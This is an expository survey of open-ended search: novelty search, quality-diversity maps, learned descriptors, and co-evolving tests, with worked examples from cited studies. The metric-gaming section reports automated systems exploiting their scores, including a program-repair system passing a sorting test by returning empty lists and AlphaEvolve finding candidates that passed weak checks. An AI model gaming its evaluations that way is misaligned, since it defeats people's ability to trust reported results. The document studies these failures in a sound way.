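# Open-Ended Search and the Co-Evolution of Environments and Evaluators

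## How automated search judges what it finds

In automated search, a program produces many candidate solutions to a problem, tests them, keeps the better ones and builds new candidates from those. Researchers have used such methods for decades to breed controllers for simulated robots. More recently they have used them to write computer programs, look for mathematical constructions and improve the software agents that do such work. Much of the vocabulary comes from evolutionary computation, which borrows it from biology. The candidates are called a population, random changes to them are called mutations, and the rule that scores them is called a fitness function.

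In most of these systems, people write the scoring rule before the search starts, and it stays fixed throughout. Biological evolution has no such rule. Species alter the conditions under which other species live, and new forms have kept appearing for billions of years. Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing novelty indefinitely. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, observed that even the most inventive evolutionary algorithms of their day "run out of steam pretty fast". Several lines of work now try to prevent this by letting the tests, environments or evaluators change during the search.

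### The parts of a search loop

A search loop has four parts. The generator makes candidates. The environment is the task or world in which a candidate acts. The evaluator decides which candidates the system keeps, and it can be a formula, a suite of software tests, an opponent, a trained model or a person. The archive stores earlier candidates so the generator can build on them or the evaluator can compare new ones with them. *CORAL* (2026) describes a search run by several AI agents with a shared memory, and it divides each step in much the same way: the agents retrieve earlier work, propose a candidate, evaluate it and update the memory.

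One example of the loop is a simulated two-legged walker from *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which introduced a system that produces obstacle courses together with controllers able to walk them. The walker moves in a two-dimensional world and has a hull on top of its legs, with a motor at each hip and knee. It is controlled by a small neural network that takes in 24 numbers. Ten are rangefinder readings of the terrain, and fourteen describe the walker's own state, such as the angle of the hull and whether each leg touches the ground. The network outputs four numbers, one per motor. It has two layers of 40 units between input and output, for a total of about 2,800 adjustable weights, and a candidate is one setting of those weights.

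A cycle begins with the current controller. The generator makes 512 variants of it by adding small random changes to the weights. Each variant then walks the course until it falls, reaches the far end or uses up 2,000 time steps. At every step the evaluator adds to the variant's score

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (torque applied),

or −100 if the walker has fallen, which ends the attempt. The algorithm then shifts the controller's weights towards those of the variants that scored well, and the next cycle starts from the result. POET's archive is a list of pairs, each holding one obstacle course and the controller now assigned to it. From time to time the system tries controllers from one course on another. It counts a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

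A system's search space is everything it could in principle produce, given how it builds candidates. For this walker, that means every setting of the weights on a fixed body. A longer search may find a better gait, but it can't add a third leg.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches over short Python programs. The user supplies a "harness" that runs each program and scores it, so anything the harness doesn't measure has no influence on the result. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, keeping the harness fixed throughout and letting only one block of the program change.

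### Three ways a fixed score fails

Researchers call a score deceptive when the path to a good solution first passes through lower-scoring ones. Walking, for example, requires both balance and rhythm. An early controller that swings the legs back and forth has the rhythm but usually falls over, so a search that scores controllers by distance discards it.

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) measured how much a search can lose by selecting directly for its goal. They evolved controllers for a three-dimensional biped that had 15 simulated seconds to travel as far as it could, with only a contact sensor on each foot. Fifty runs selected for distance travelled, and another 50 used novelty search, which ignores distance and favours controllers whose movements differ from those seen before. The distance runs averaged 2.88 metres, with a best of 6.8, while the novelty runs averaged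 4.04, with a best of 13.7. More than 40% of the distance runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, as one would expect if the distance score had discarded useful rhythm early on. The novelty runs varied much more (a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04), so the result is better evidence against the distance score than for novelty as a reliable replacement.

The POET walker got stuck in a similar way. Its designers took courses that POET had produced and solved, and trained fresh controllers on them directly with the same scoring formula. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. These controllers walked up to a difficult obstacle and froze, because the formula deducts almost nothing for standing still but 100 points for a clumsy first jump, and a controller has to make many clumsy jumps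 before it makes a good one.

Saturation is a different failure, in which all the candidates pass and the test no longer distinguishes between them. In POET, one walker learned to move across flat ground half-kneeling and scored 309. The system copied it to a course with small stumps, where kneeling made it stumble, and after several hundred rounds of training the copy learned to stand up and jump. When the system moved the standing controller back to the flat course and kept training it, it reached 349. Both scores are far above the pass mark of 230, so a pass-or-fail test on the flat course cannot distinguish the two gaits. The full score does, but that did not help the kneeling walker, which made no substantive progress in 3,000 further iterations on flat ground alone.

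When every candidate fails, a search again has little to guide it. POET therefore admits a new course only if the controller that starts on it scores between 50 and 300. Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they choose what to measure. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they touch, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the touching ones. Unlike the count, the distance score gives some credit for a near miss.

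The third failure is metric gaming, in which the score goes up but the quality it was meant to track does not. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of it. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together, scoring each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, so Sims had to let each one settle before the measurement began. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, first scoring the height of the centre of gravity, and some evolved into static towers. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole up into the air.

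Software tests can also be gamed. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that had to fix a faulty sorting routine. It made the routine return an empty list every time, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order. Their collection contains 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions, so it shows how gaming happens but not how often. The problem persists with better generators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. When the checking program tested a condition only at sample points, or relied on a cheap language model, the search found candidates that passed the check without satisfying the mathematical requirements. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that without a smooth, carefully shaped score, such searches tend to either stagnate or exploit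 loopholes.

In nearly all these cases, a person noticed the problem and rewrote the score. This works, though Krcah's second attempt shows that a fix can create a new loophole. The approach also depends on someone looking at the candidates as well as their scores.

### What can change while a search runs

Quality-diversity search looks for many different candidates, each good of its kind, instead of one best candidate. It needs one function that scores a candidate's quality as a single number and another, the behaviour descriptor, that gives a short list of measurements for deciding whether two candidates behave differently. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides the range of possible descriptors into a grid. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the system picks a stored candidate at random, modifies it, evaluates the result and assigns it to the cell that matches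 its descriptor. Each cell keeps only the best candidate found for it. If the descriptor for the two-legged walker included the height of the hull, kneeling and standing gaits would fall in different cells and would stop competing. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes an earlier quality-diversity method that produced walking creatures ranging "from little hoppers to imposing quadrupeds" in a single population. In the standard version, as *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) notes, people choose the descriptor in advance, so they also decide in advance which differences count.

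Co-evolution is a process in which two or more changing populations or components alter the selection pressure on each other. Stanley and colleagues give the example of trees and giraffes. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving, and they made a quite different solution, the giraffe, possible. In computing, the partners might be players of a game, or programs and the tests that try to break them. The influence has to run both ways, so a teacher who gives a walker harder courses on a fixed timetable is not co-evolving with it, because nothing the walker does affects the timetable. Co-evolution is attractive because each side's progress sets the other a new problem, which should delay saturation. According to Lehman and Stanley, however, the two sides often settle into mediocrity, or cycle through the same behaviours, or one gets so far ahead that the other has nothing left to learn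 from.

Discussions of "changing the test" often conflate three changes with different effects. One is changing the environments, as POET does when it widens gaps and raises stumps but keeps the same scoring formula. A controller may score lower on a harder course, but any flaw in the formula would carry over to every new course.

The standard of judgement can also change during a search. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that earlier self-improving coding agents, which rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score best, all relied on a criterion fixed from outside. They argue that this leaves such agents exposed to saturated benchmarks, biased judges and gaming. Their system makes the judge part of the search. In its coding experiments, an AI code reviewer helps to score the coding agents and stays fixed for a stretch of search called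 an epoch. Meanwhile, rival reviewers compete on a separate set of code changes already labelled as accepted or rejected, and one replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on that set.

The space of possible candidates can change too. POET's walker has a fixed body, and its designers acknowledged that this limits the obstacles it can ever get over. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) addressed this limit by letting the body evolve along with the controller, which allows walkers that no setting of the original 2,800 weights could have described. A new course or a new judge changes which candidates survive but does not by itself expand the space of possible candidates. A later section covers Taylor's formal argument about whether it can ever do more than affect survival.

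### Three kinds of open-endedness

Whether a search has produced something new depends on what one compares its results with. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) compares them with a reference model, which consists of a description of the system and the concepts used to write that description. Taylor distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness, each of which requires the system to keep producing adaptive novelties.

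Exploratory open-endedness is the continuing production of novelties that the existing description can already express. In Taylor's example, a virtual creature has a limb of a length not seen before. This novelty is exploratory because the description already includes limb length, and only the value is new.

A system shows expansive open-endedness when it keeps producing novelties that change the description but need no new concept. Suppose the creatures have only moved like snakes, and one appears that walks on legs. The description needs a new entry, but the existing concept of moving forward over land covers walking.

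Transformational open-endedness is the continuing production of novelties that require a new concept. Taylor's example is the appearance of flight in a world where all movement had been along the ground. A single flying creature would be a transformational novelty, but the system would not be open-ended in this sense unless other novelties of comparable depth followed.

Taylor calls these "potential" examples because the flying creature would be unremarkable under a reference model that already contained flight. Researchers disagree about which model to use and whether to update it as the system runs, which matters a great deal for measuring open-endedness.

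The scheme comes from *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016), where the three types of novelty are called variation, innovation and emergence. Banzhaf and colleagues did not count variation as open-ended. They note that a car changes in many ways as it is used, but the number and kind of its parts stay the same. Taylor does count variation, because even a space of fixed size may be too large for any process to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe. A system that kept producing useful new gaits for as long as it ran would therefore be open-ended under Taylor's definition but not under the earlier one.

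Both versions resemble the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity, which distinguishes combining familiar ideas, exploring a space of ideas, and changing the rules that define the space. Taylor matches combining to expansive novelty, exploring to exploratory novelty, and changing the rules to transformational novelty. The match with transformational novelty is the most convincing. The match between combining and expansive novelty is loose, because Taylor's own definition counts recombining existing components as exploratory. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) note in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* that Taylor leaves the parallel largely unexplained, and that an earlier comparison had drawn it differently.

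Any system that changes its own tests raises two questions. The first is whether it can reliably improve its standards. When Sims's creatures fell over instead of walking, Sims could see that the score was wrong. If the search also revises the score, it still needs a way to tell a better standard from one that is merely easier to satisfy. The second question is whether revising the standards leads to new kinds of things or to better examples of the kinds the system could already make. A code reviewer might grow steadily more accurate while the programs it approves stay similar in kind, so the two questions need separate answers.

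## Novelty scores and diversity maps that change as the search proceeds

The simplest way to make a criterion change during a search is to have it depend on what the search has already found, which requires no new scoring rule or second population of judges. A novelty score, for example, measures how far a candidate's behaviour is from behaviours already seen, so each discovery lowers the score of later candidates that resemble it.

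### Scoring candidates by their distance from earlier ones

Novelty search takes an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and replaces the fitness function with a novelty score. The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where the robot ended up and ignored the route. After each trial, the algorithm compares the robot's descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots. It finds the k nearest and averages the distances to them:

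ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and dist is the designer's chosen measure of difference. A high novelty score means that few earlier candidates behaved similarly. Candidates with high scores reproduce, and any candidate that scores above a set threshold also enters the archive permanently.

Suppose robots run along a corridor, and each robot's descriptor is the distance at which it stops. Let k be 3 and the threshold be 2. To keep the arithmetic short, we compare each robot only with the archive.

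| Stopping points in the archive | Novelty of a robot that stops at 10 | Novelty of a robot that stops at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | (8 + 9 + 10) / 3 = 9 | (2 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | (0 + 8 + 9) / 3 = 5.7 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 9, 10, 12 | (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 | 3 |

The first robot to stop at 10 scores 9 and enters the archive. An exact repeat would still score 5.7, because the score is an average over three neighbours and only one of them matches. Once robots that stopped at 9 and 12 have joined the archive, another robot that stops at 10 scores only 1 and is not added.

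In their 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two simulated mazes with dead ends that ran close to the goal. Some runs rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, some rewarded novelty, and others assigned scores at random. All of them evolved the robots' neural networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. On the easier maze, novelty search and the distance score both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the distance score about 56,000. On the harder maze, robots had to pass through areas with much worse distance scores to reach the goal. Novelty search succeeded there in 39 of 40 runs, the distance score in 3, and random scoring in 4.

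That advantage depended on the maze's walls, which limited the ways a robot could behave differently. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the distance score in 2, which is not a significant difference. A robot could now reach a new place by heading into the empty space outside at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about the maze.

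### Whether novelty is just another objective

*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) defines the goal of pure novelty search as maximising the novelty score instead of an objective function. Under this definition, one could fairly describe novelty search as ordinary optimisation with an unusual but fixed objective, because people choose the descriptor, the distance measure, k and the threshold before the run and don't change them during it.

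The best reply is in the table above, where the robot that stops at 10 at first outranks the one that stops at 4 and later ranks below it, although neither robot has changed. No fixed function of the robot alone can produce both orders. A search can settle on a peak of an ordinary objective, but under a novelty score, settling anywhere lowers the reward there. The dead ends that trapped the distance runs therefore could not hold novelty search for long. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information its score gives about how to reach it, so the ability to escape dead ends should matter most on hard problems.

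The reply is right about the scores, but the rule that produces them is still fixed, and the results depend heavily on the descriptor. Lehman and Stanley reran the hard maze with the robot's distance from the goal as its descriptor. Two robots at the same distance now counted as identical even if they had finished in different parts of the maze. The archive and the novelty formula stayed the same, but the number of successful runs fell from 39 out of 40 to 11.

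Other changes to the descriptor did much less harm. One version recorded the robot's position 200 times along its route, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, and performance did not drop significantly. Another divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. This made the search about three times slower, but it was still far more successful than search guided by the distance score. The amount of detail evidently mattered less than whether the descriptor distinguished behaviours that led in different directions. An archive cannot correct a poor descriptor, because it stores only what the descriptor measures.

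### Maps with axes chosen in advance

MAP-Elites, the grid method described earlier, uses the descriptor's measurements as the axes of a map. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives the example of a search for fast robots. The user picks speed as the measure of quality and chooses axes such as height, weight and energy used per metre. The algorithm looks for the fastest robot in every cell, including the cell for tall, heavy, inefficient robots.

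A design of any speed can enter an empty cell, but to enter an occupied one it must be faster than the design already there. Admission therefore gets harder as the map fills. Unlike a novelty score, the map still rewards improving a familiar kind of design. An altered copy of a stored design often lands in a different cell from its parent, so changing a light robot may produce the fastest heavy one. Some cells stay empty, either because the combination of traits is physically impossible or because the search never finds it.

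When the axes are chosen in advance, the map can discard something new. Suppose the axes are height, weight and energy use, and a hopping robot and a walking robot match on all three. They fall in the same cell, and the map keeps only the faster one, even if the slower one is the first hopper the search has produced. With an axis for the number of feet on the ground, the map would keep both, but someone would have to think of that axis before the run. Mouret and Clune also describe a version that splits large cells into smaller ones as the search proceeds. This makes finer distinctions along the existing axes but adds no new axes.

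*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still uses a given descriptor and a finite grid. It measures success by coverage, the fraction of cells that hold a candidate, and by QD-score, the sum of the stored candidates' fitness values. If a faster walker replaced the hopper, coverage would stay the same and the QD-score would rise, so neither measure would show that the hopper was lost.

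### Descriptors learned during the search

*Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully, 2019) introduced AURORA, a method that learns the descriptor from recordings of what the robots do, such as the path of a puck pushed by a robot arm. A trained program called an encoder compresses each recording into a few numbers, which serve as the descriptor.

The encoder can be one half of an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first network reduces the recording to a few numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the recording from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, which pushes the numbers to capture the main ways in which the recordings vary. The search then goes as follows:

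1. Run random controllers, record what happens and train the encoder on the recordings.
2. Run an ordinary quality-diversity search, with the encoder supplying each new candidate's descriptor.
3. After a set number of rounds, retrain the encoder on the recordings of every controller in the archive.
4. Compute new descriptors for all of those controllers and store them again under the new descriptors.
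5. Return to step 2.

The retraining matters because solutions from early in a search tend to be less diverse than later ones, as *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) points out. Cully retrained the encoder often at first and then at increasingly long intervals, with the last update after 3,150 of 5,000 rounds.

Step 4 can discard controllers that the search found earlier. For example, suppose the descriptor is a single number and stored controllers must lie at least 0.3 apart. At first the encoder gives two walking gaits the values 0.2 and 0.6, so both stay. The search then discovers robots that roll onto their backs, and the retrained encoder uses most of its range to separate rolling from walking. The two gaits now get 0.40 and 0.45, so the archive keeps only the one with the higher fitness. According to Cully, the archive often shrinks after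 an update and then quickly grows again as the search finds new types of behaviour. Even so, the search may never find the discarded gait again.

Retraining can also stretch or shrink the whole space of descriptors, so a fixed minimum distance would not keep the same meaning. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, therefore adjust it in every round:

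new minimum distance = old minimum distance × [1 + K × (archive size − target size)]

K is a constant that sets how strongly the rule reacts. The rule raises the minimum distance when the archive has too many controllers and lowers it when there are too few. At regular intervals, the algorithm empties the archive and tries to add each controller back using the current minimum distance, which drops those that are now too close to another. When Grillotti and Cully did this every 500 rounds instead of every 10, the minimum distance could climb too far between updates. The next update then deleted too many controllers, and the search covered fewer behaviours.

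In AURORA, both the encoder and the minimum distance change during the search, so whether two behaviours count as different can change too. People still choose the sensors, the training loss (the reconstruction error that training tries to reduce), the distance formula, the descriptor length and the fitness function, and these stay fixed. If a camera films the robot only from above, AURORA cannot distinguish two gaits that look the same from above but put very different loads on the joints. The training loss also gives more weight to movements that alter many pixels than to those that alter few, regardless of which are more useful to the robot.

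Even so, the learned descriptors did well in tests. Grillotti and Cully ran AURORA 20 times on each of three simulated tasks. In one task, a six-legged robot moved for three seconds, then an overhead camera took a picture made up of 12,288 numbers, which the encoder reduced to ten. Another version used a hand-written descriptor, the robot's final position. AURORA reached nearly as many different positions as that version and found a wider range of body orientations. In some runs, it produced robots that rolled onto their backs.

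In an air-hockey task, AURORA found more varied paths for the puck, but the hand-written version found more efficient ways to reach each final position. In all three tasks, the recording contained enough information to work out the hand-written descriptor, so the experiments do not show what happens when people choose the wrong sensor. In a separate comparison in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with predefined descriptors.

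One of Grillotti and Cully's checks suggests that the order of discovery can affect the criterion. AURORA updates its encoder without ever resetting it. In their maze task, with a two-number descriptor, some robots that had finished close together in the maze had descriptors far apart. This problem largely disappeared when Grillotti and Cully trained a fresh encoder on the same final archive. Two searches that had found the same behaviours in a different order might therefore differ in which behaviours they treat as alike.

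### Fixed and changing axes compared

A changing axis is not always better than a well-chosen fixed one. Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette (2023), in *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites*, filled maps with terrains, each paired with a virtual creature that moved across it. One version used the terrain's maximum height and average steepness as its axes. The other used an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the terrain as one axis, so unfamiliar-looking terrains lay further along it. The system retrained the autoencoder every 100 rounds. Each time, some pairs from separate cells fell into the same one, and coverage dipped slightly.

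Over 29 runs each, the two versions solved about the same number of terrains, but the one with fixed axes solved more of the difficult ones. It also covered more of a separate reference map, though this is weaker evidence because, as Norstein and colleagues acknowledge, the map used the same height and steepness axes.

Several methods from 2025 try to give learned descriptors a firmer theoretical basis or a map that fits them better. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives descriptors from how often a controller visits each state and what it does there. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that distances between these descriptors, before a final compression, approach a standard statistical distance between the visiting patterns as the number of samples and dimensions grows. This defines precisely how different two controllers are, which reconstruction error does not. However, the definition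 is still fixed and covers only the states and actions that the simulator represents.

An ordinary grid also works poorly with learned descriptors, because their range isn't known in advance and their values change at each retraining. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns the grid as well, while *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) searches for sounds using two-dimensional maps that the system restructures as it runs. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) reports that its rule for deciding which candidates compete works in unbounded descriptor spaces that keep changing.

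Chen (2026), in *Loreley*, tested whether a shifting map leads to better final results than a simpler search. AI coding agents tried to speed up Zstandard, a widely used data-compression library, by editing its source code. Loreley turns each version of the code into a list of 1,536 numbers, reduces the list to three coordinates and uses them to place the version in a grid of 64 cells. After every four new versions, it recalculates the coordinates and rebuilds the archive from the versions it still holds.

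Chen compared Loreley with two simpler methods, one that always edited the best version so far and another that started from the original code each time. Each method had 48 attempts, and Chen repeated the comparison seven times. On test data the agents had not seen, editing the best version so far made compression 0.96% faster on average, compared with 0.82% for Loreley and 0.50% for fresh starts. The differences between Loreley and the other two methods were small enough to be due to chance.

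Four of Loreley's seven final winners descended from a version that the archive kept but a keep-only-the-best rule would have dropped. Keeping such versions brought no measurable advantage over 48 attempts, though Chen notes that a short search may favour immediate improvement. Loreley also differed in several ways from the systems it was compared with, so the experiment cannot show what the shifting descriptor contributed.

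### Novelty that is only noise

A search that rewards novelty can end up collecting meaningless variation. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) discusses this as the "noisy TV" problem. The name comes from an imagined agent that seeks out whatever it cannot predict. It would stay in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. Similarly, in a novelty search on a maze with a randomly slippery floor, one unchanged controller would finish in a different place on each trial and could keep earning a high score.

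Learned descriptors may be especially vulnerable to noise, because it can affect the encoder as well as the scores. Grillotti and Cully tried a version of AURORA that favored parents whose recordings the autoencoder reconstructed worst. This helped early on in two of the three tasks, but with the six-legged robot, the range of positions reached fell significantly after 5,000 rounds. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the archive had filled with outliers, which made poor training data for the encoder, but they did not test this.

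One proposed remedy is to reward learnability as well as novelty, an idea that *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* credits to Hughes and colleagues. Static isn't learnable because watching more of it never improves one's predictions, whereas an unfamiliar gait becomes predictable with practice. Other systems, covered in a later section, require candidates to meet a minimum standard or ask a language model what is interesting.

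Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, combined novelty with a requirement for stability. Lenia is a family of simulated worlds that extends Conway's Game of Life to continuous values. The Game of Life is a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. Some Lenia patterns hold together and move like microscopic organisms. Lorantos and Spector expected that a search aimed only at exploration would mostly find patterns that exploded or faded away.

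Lorantos and Spector gave each pattern three scores based on a learned descriptor. The first was higher if the pattern changed little over time, the second if it was far from the average pattern, and the third if few archived patterns were near it. One pattern dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. A pattern's fitness was the negative of the number of archived patterns that dominated it, so a pattern dominated by three others had a fitness of −3. Lorantos and Spector call these objectives intrinsic because they depend on the current population instead of a set goal, although people wrote all three formulas.

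The comparison method used only the stability score. Lorantos and Spector ran each method 50 times for 2,500 generations, with 256 new patterns per generation and room for 1,024 in the archive. The three-part ranking raised the average mass of the patterns by 0.73% and the variety of their learned descriptors by 0.91%. It lowered their complexity by 1.06%, as estimated from how well a recording of each pattern compressed. All three differences were statistically significant.

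Lorantos and Spector interpret the results as evidence of greater exploration, and the drop in complexity as a sign of more modular structure. The measurements give only weak support for either claim. Two of the three scores directly reward patterns with unusual descriptors, so a slight rise in descriptor variety is close to what the ranking selects for. A smaller compressed file could mean either modular structure or a simpler pattern. The comparison method also used AURORA, which already keeps dissimilar patterns, so the new ranking may have had little to add.

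## Tests that evolve against the solutions they judge

Novelty scores and diversity maps change which behaviours count as different, but not how quality is measured. Competitive co-evolution changes the tests of quality as well. A second population, of test cases or opponents, evolves alongside the candidates, and its members survive by exposing the candidates' faults.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

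Hillis (1990) tried this on sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are out of order. A network with fewer comparators sorts with less work. For lists of 16 numbers, the best known network had shrunk from 65 comparators in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

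A network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list, so 65,536 tests can fully check a 16-number network. During the search, Hillis used a random sample of tests and scored each network by the percentage it sorted correctly. The population held 65,536 networks of 60 to 120 comparators, spread over a grid. They all started with the same 32 comparators, and the rest were random. Most of the shortest known networks share this 32-comparator pattern. In each generation, the better half bred with partners nearby on the grid. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparators, which only equalled the 1962 design.

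Hillis identified two problems. Populations settled on a reasonable network that they could not improve without first making it worse. Also, within a few generations, almost all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish between them.

Random tests can miss a fault in a sorting network. A correct network for three numbers compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, it still sorts seven of the eight possible lists of 0s and 1s and fails only on 1, 1, 0. A random test therefore has a one-in-eight chance of exposing the fault, and in a network for 16 numbers the chance can be far smaller.

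Hillis then let the tests evolve. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists that shared a grid location with a network. The network's score depended on how many of those lists it sorted, and the parasite's score was the number the network got wrong. In the three-number case, parasites containing the list 1, 1, 0 would multiply wherever the faulty network was common. This kept the networks from settling on one flawed design, because the tests that a design failed spread along with it. The best network from these runs had 61 comparators, one more than the best known network.

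The comparison between the two versions does not fully isolate the effect of the parasites. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, points out that only the version with parasites used grid locations to decide which tests a network faced. Testing also took less computation with parasites, and Hillis describes runs of tens of thousands of generations, so extra search time may explain some of the gain.

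The choice of tests evolved in this system, but the rule for passing a test stayed the same, because a list is either in order or not. Anyone could check the final network on all 65,536 lists. Many later uses of co-evolution, such as games between evolving players, have no such exhaustive check.

### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973, as Miconi recounts, the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that the chance of a group of related species dying out did not depend on how long the group had already existed. His explanation, called the Red Queen hypothesis, was that a species' competitors, predators and prey keep evolving too, which cancels out its own improvements. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run just to stay in the same place. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is named after the hypothesis.

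The hypothesis leaves open whether co-evolving species make lasting improvements. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that they can. Modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than their ancestors were at catching theirs, but they might easily catch the prey of 40 million years ago. Dawkins and Krebs called this cumulative improvement an arms race, and many early researchers in artificial evolution expected co-evolution to produce one.

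A score against current opponents cannot show whether an arms race is happening. Suppose the average network passes 15 of its parasite's 20 tests in both generation 100 and generation 1,000. Both sides may have improved, neither may have changed, or both may have got worse. Rankings are also unreliable. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) notes that the order of candidates can change drastically as the population of opponents drifts.

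Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, chose a task small enough to run every candidate on every possible test. They then calculated the correlation between candidates' scores on the full set and their scores on the evolving tests. A high correlation means that the evolving tests rank candidates much as the full set would. Researchers can rarely make this check on practical problems, because the full set of tests is too large.

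### How competitive co-evolution fails

Cycling can occur when superiority is intransitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, built three simple "number games" to study this and related effects. In the intransitive game, each player is a pair of numbers. The game compares two players only in the position where their numbers are closer, and the player with the higher number there wins.

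Suppose a population starts at (3, 1). It loses to (0, 2), because the two are closer on the second number and 2 is more than 1. Then (1, 0) beats (0, 2) on the first number, where they are closer. Each newcomer has beaten its predecessor, yet the population is now lower on both numbers than when it started. Since (3, 1) would beat (1, 0), the sequence can repeat.

Biologists have found such cycles in nature. Miconi mentions a Californian lizard whose throat can be orange, blue or yellow as a possible case. *Experimental Evolution* describes work by Buskirk and colleagues in which the replacement happened within a single lineage, so that descendants that beat their immediate ancestors were no fitter than more distant ancestors.

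A different failure, called disengagement or loss of gradient, happens when one side wins everything. If every network fails all 20 of its parasite's tests, every network scores 0 and every parasite scores 20. Selection on both sides then becomes random, even though some networks may still be better than others.

Finer scores can help prevent disengagement. Miconi never saw it in experiments with virtual creatures that competed for a box, because the scores were continuous and even a creature with no chance of winning could score higher if it lost by a smaller margin. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposed making parasites (the tests) less virulent by giving the highest scores to those that defeat many of their hosts (the solutions) but not all. Tests that every solution fails then lose their advantage. Trials on sorting networks suggested that this can help.

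Both sides can also get stuck in a stable state where they perform poorly but neither gains by changing. Suppose two populations of chess players always attack early, so their games never reach an endgame. A player with better endgame skills then gets no credit for them. Those skills would count against an opponent who could prolong the game, but selection removes that ability if its early forms lose more games. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites Ficici and Pollack's 1998 work on how hard it is to avoid both this outcome and the collapse of one side.

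An observer sees little change in a population that has settled into a mediocre stable state. Cycling is deceptive in a different way, because the population keeps changing and each change is a real improvement against its current opponents.

### One cycle under three scoring rules

The choice of scoring rule affects whether a search keeps cycling through the same candidates. In the table below, a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Each row gives one candidate's results, and a candidate draws against a copy of itself.

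| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Averaged over the three opponents, every candidate scores ½, but in a real search the average depends on which opponents are common. In a population with eight copies of B and one each of A and C, A averages 0.85, B averages 0.5 and C averages 0.15, so A spreads. Once there are eight copies of A, C averages 0.85. The average-score rule therefore drives the cycle, because it always favours whatever beats the current majority.

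Lorantos and Spector ranked Lenia patterns by Pareto dominance. The same rule applies here if the result against each opponent counts as a separate score, so a better result against one opponent cannot make up for a worse result against another. Candidate A does better than candidate B against A and B but worse against C, so neither dominates the other. The same holds for the other two pairs, so a search using this rule keeps all three candidates.

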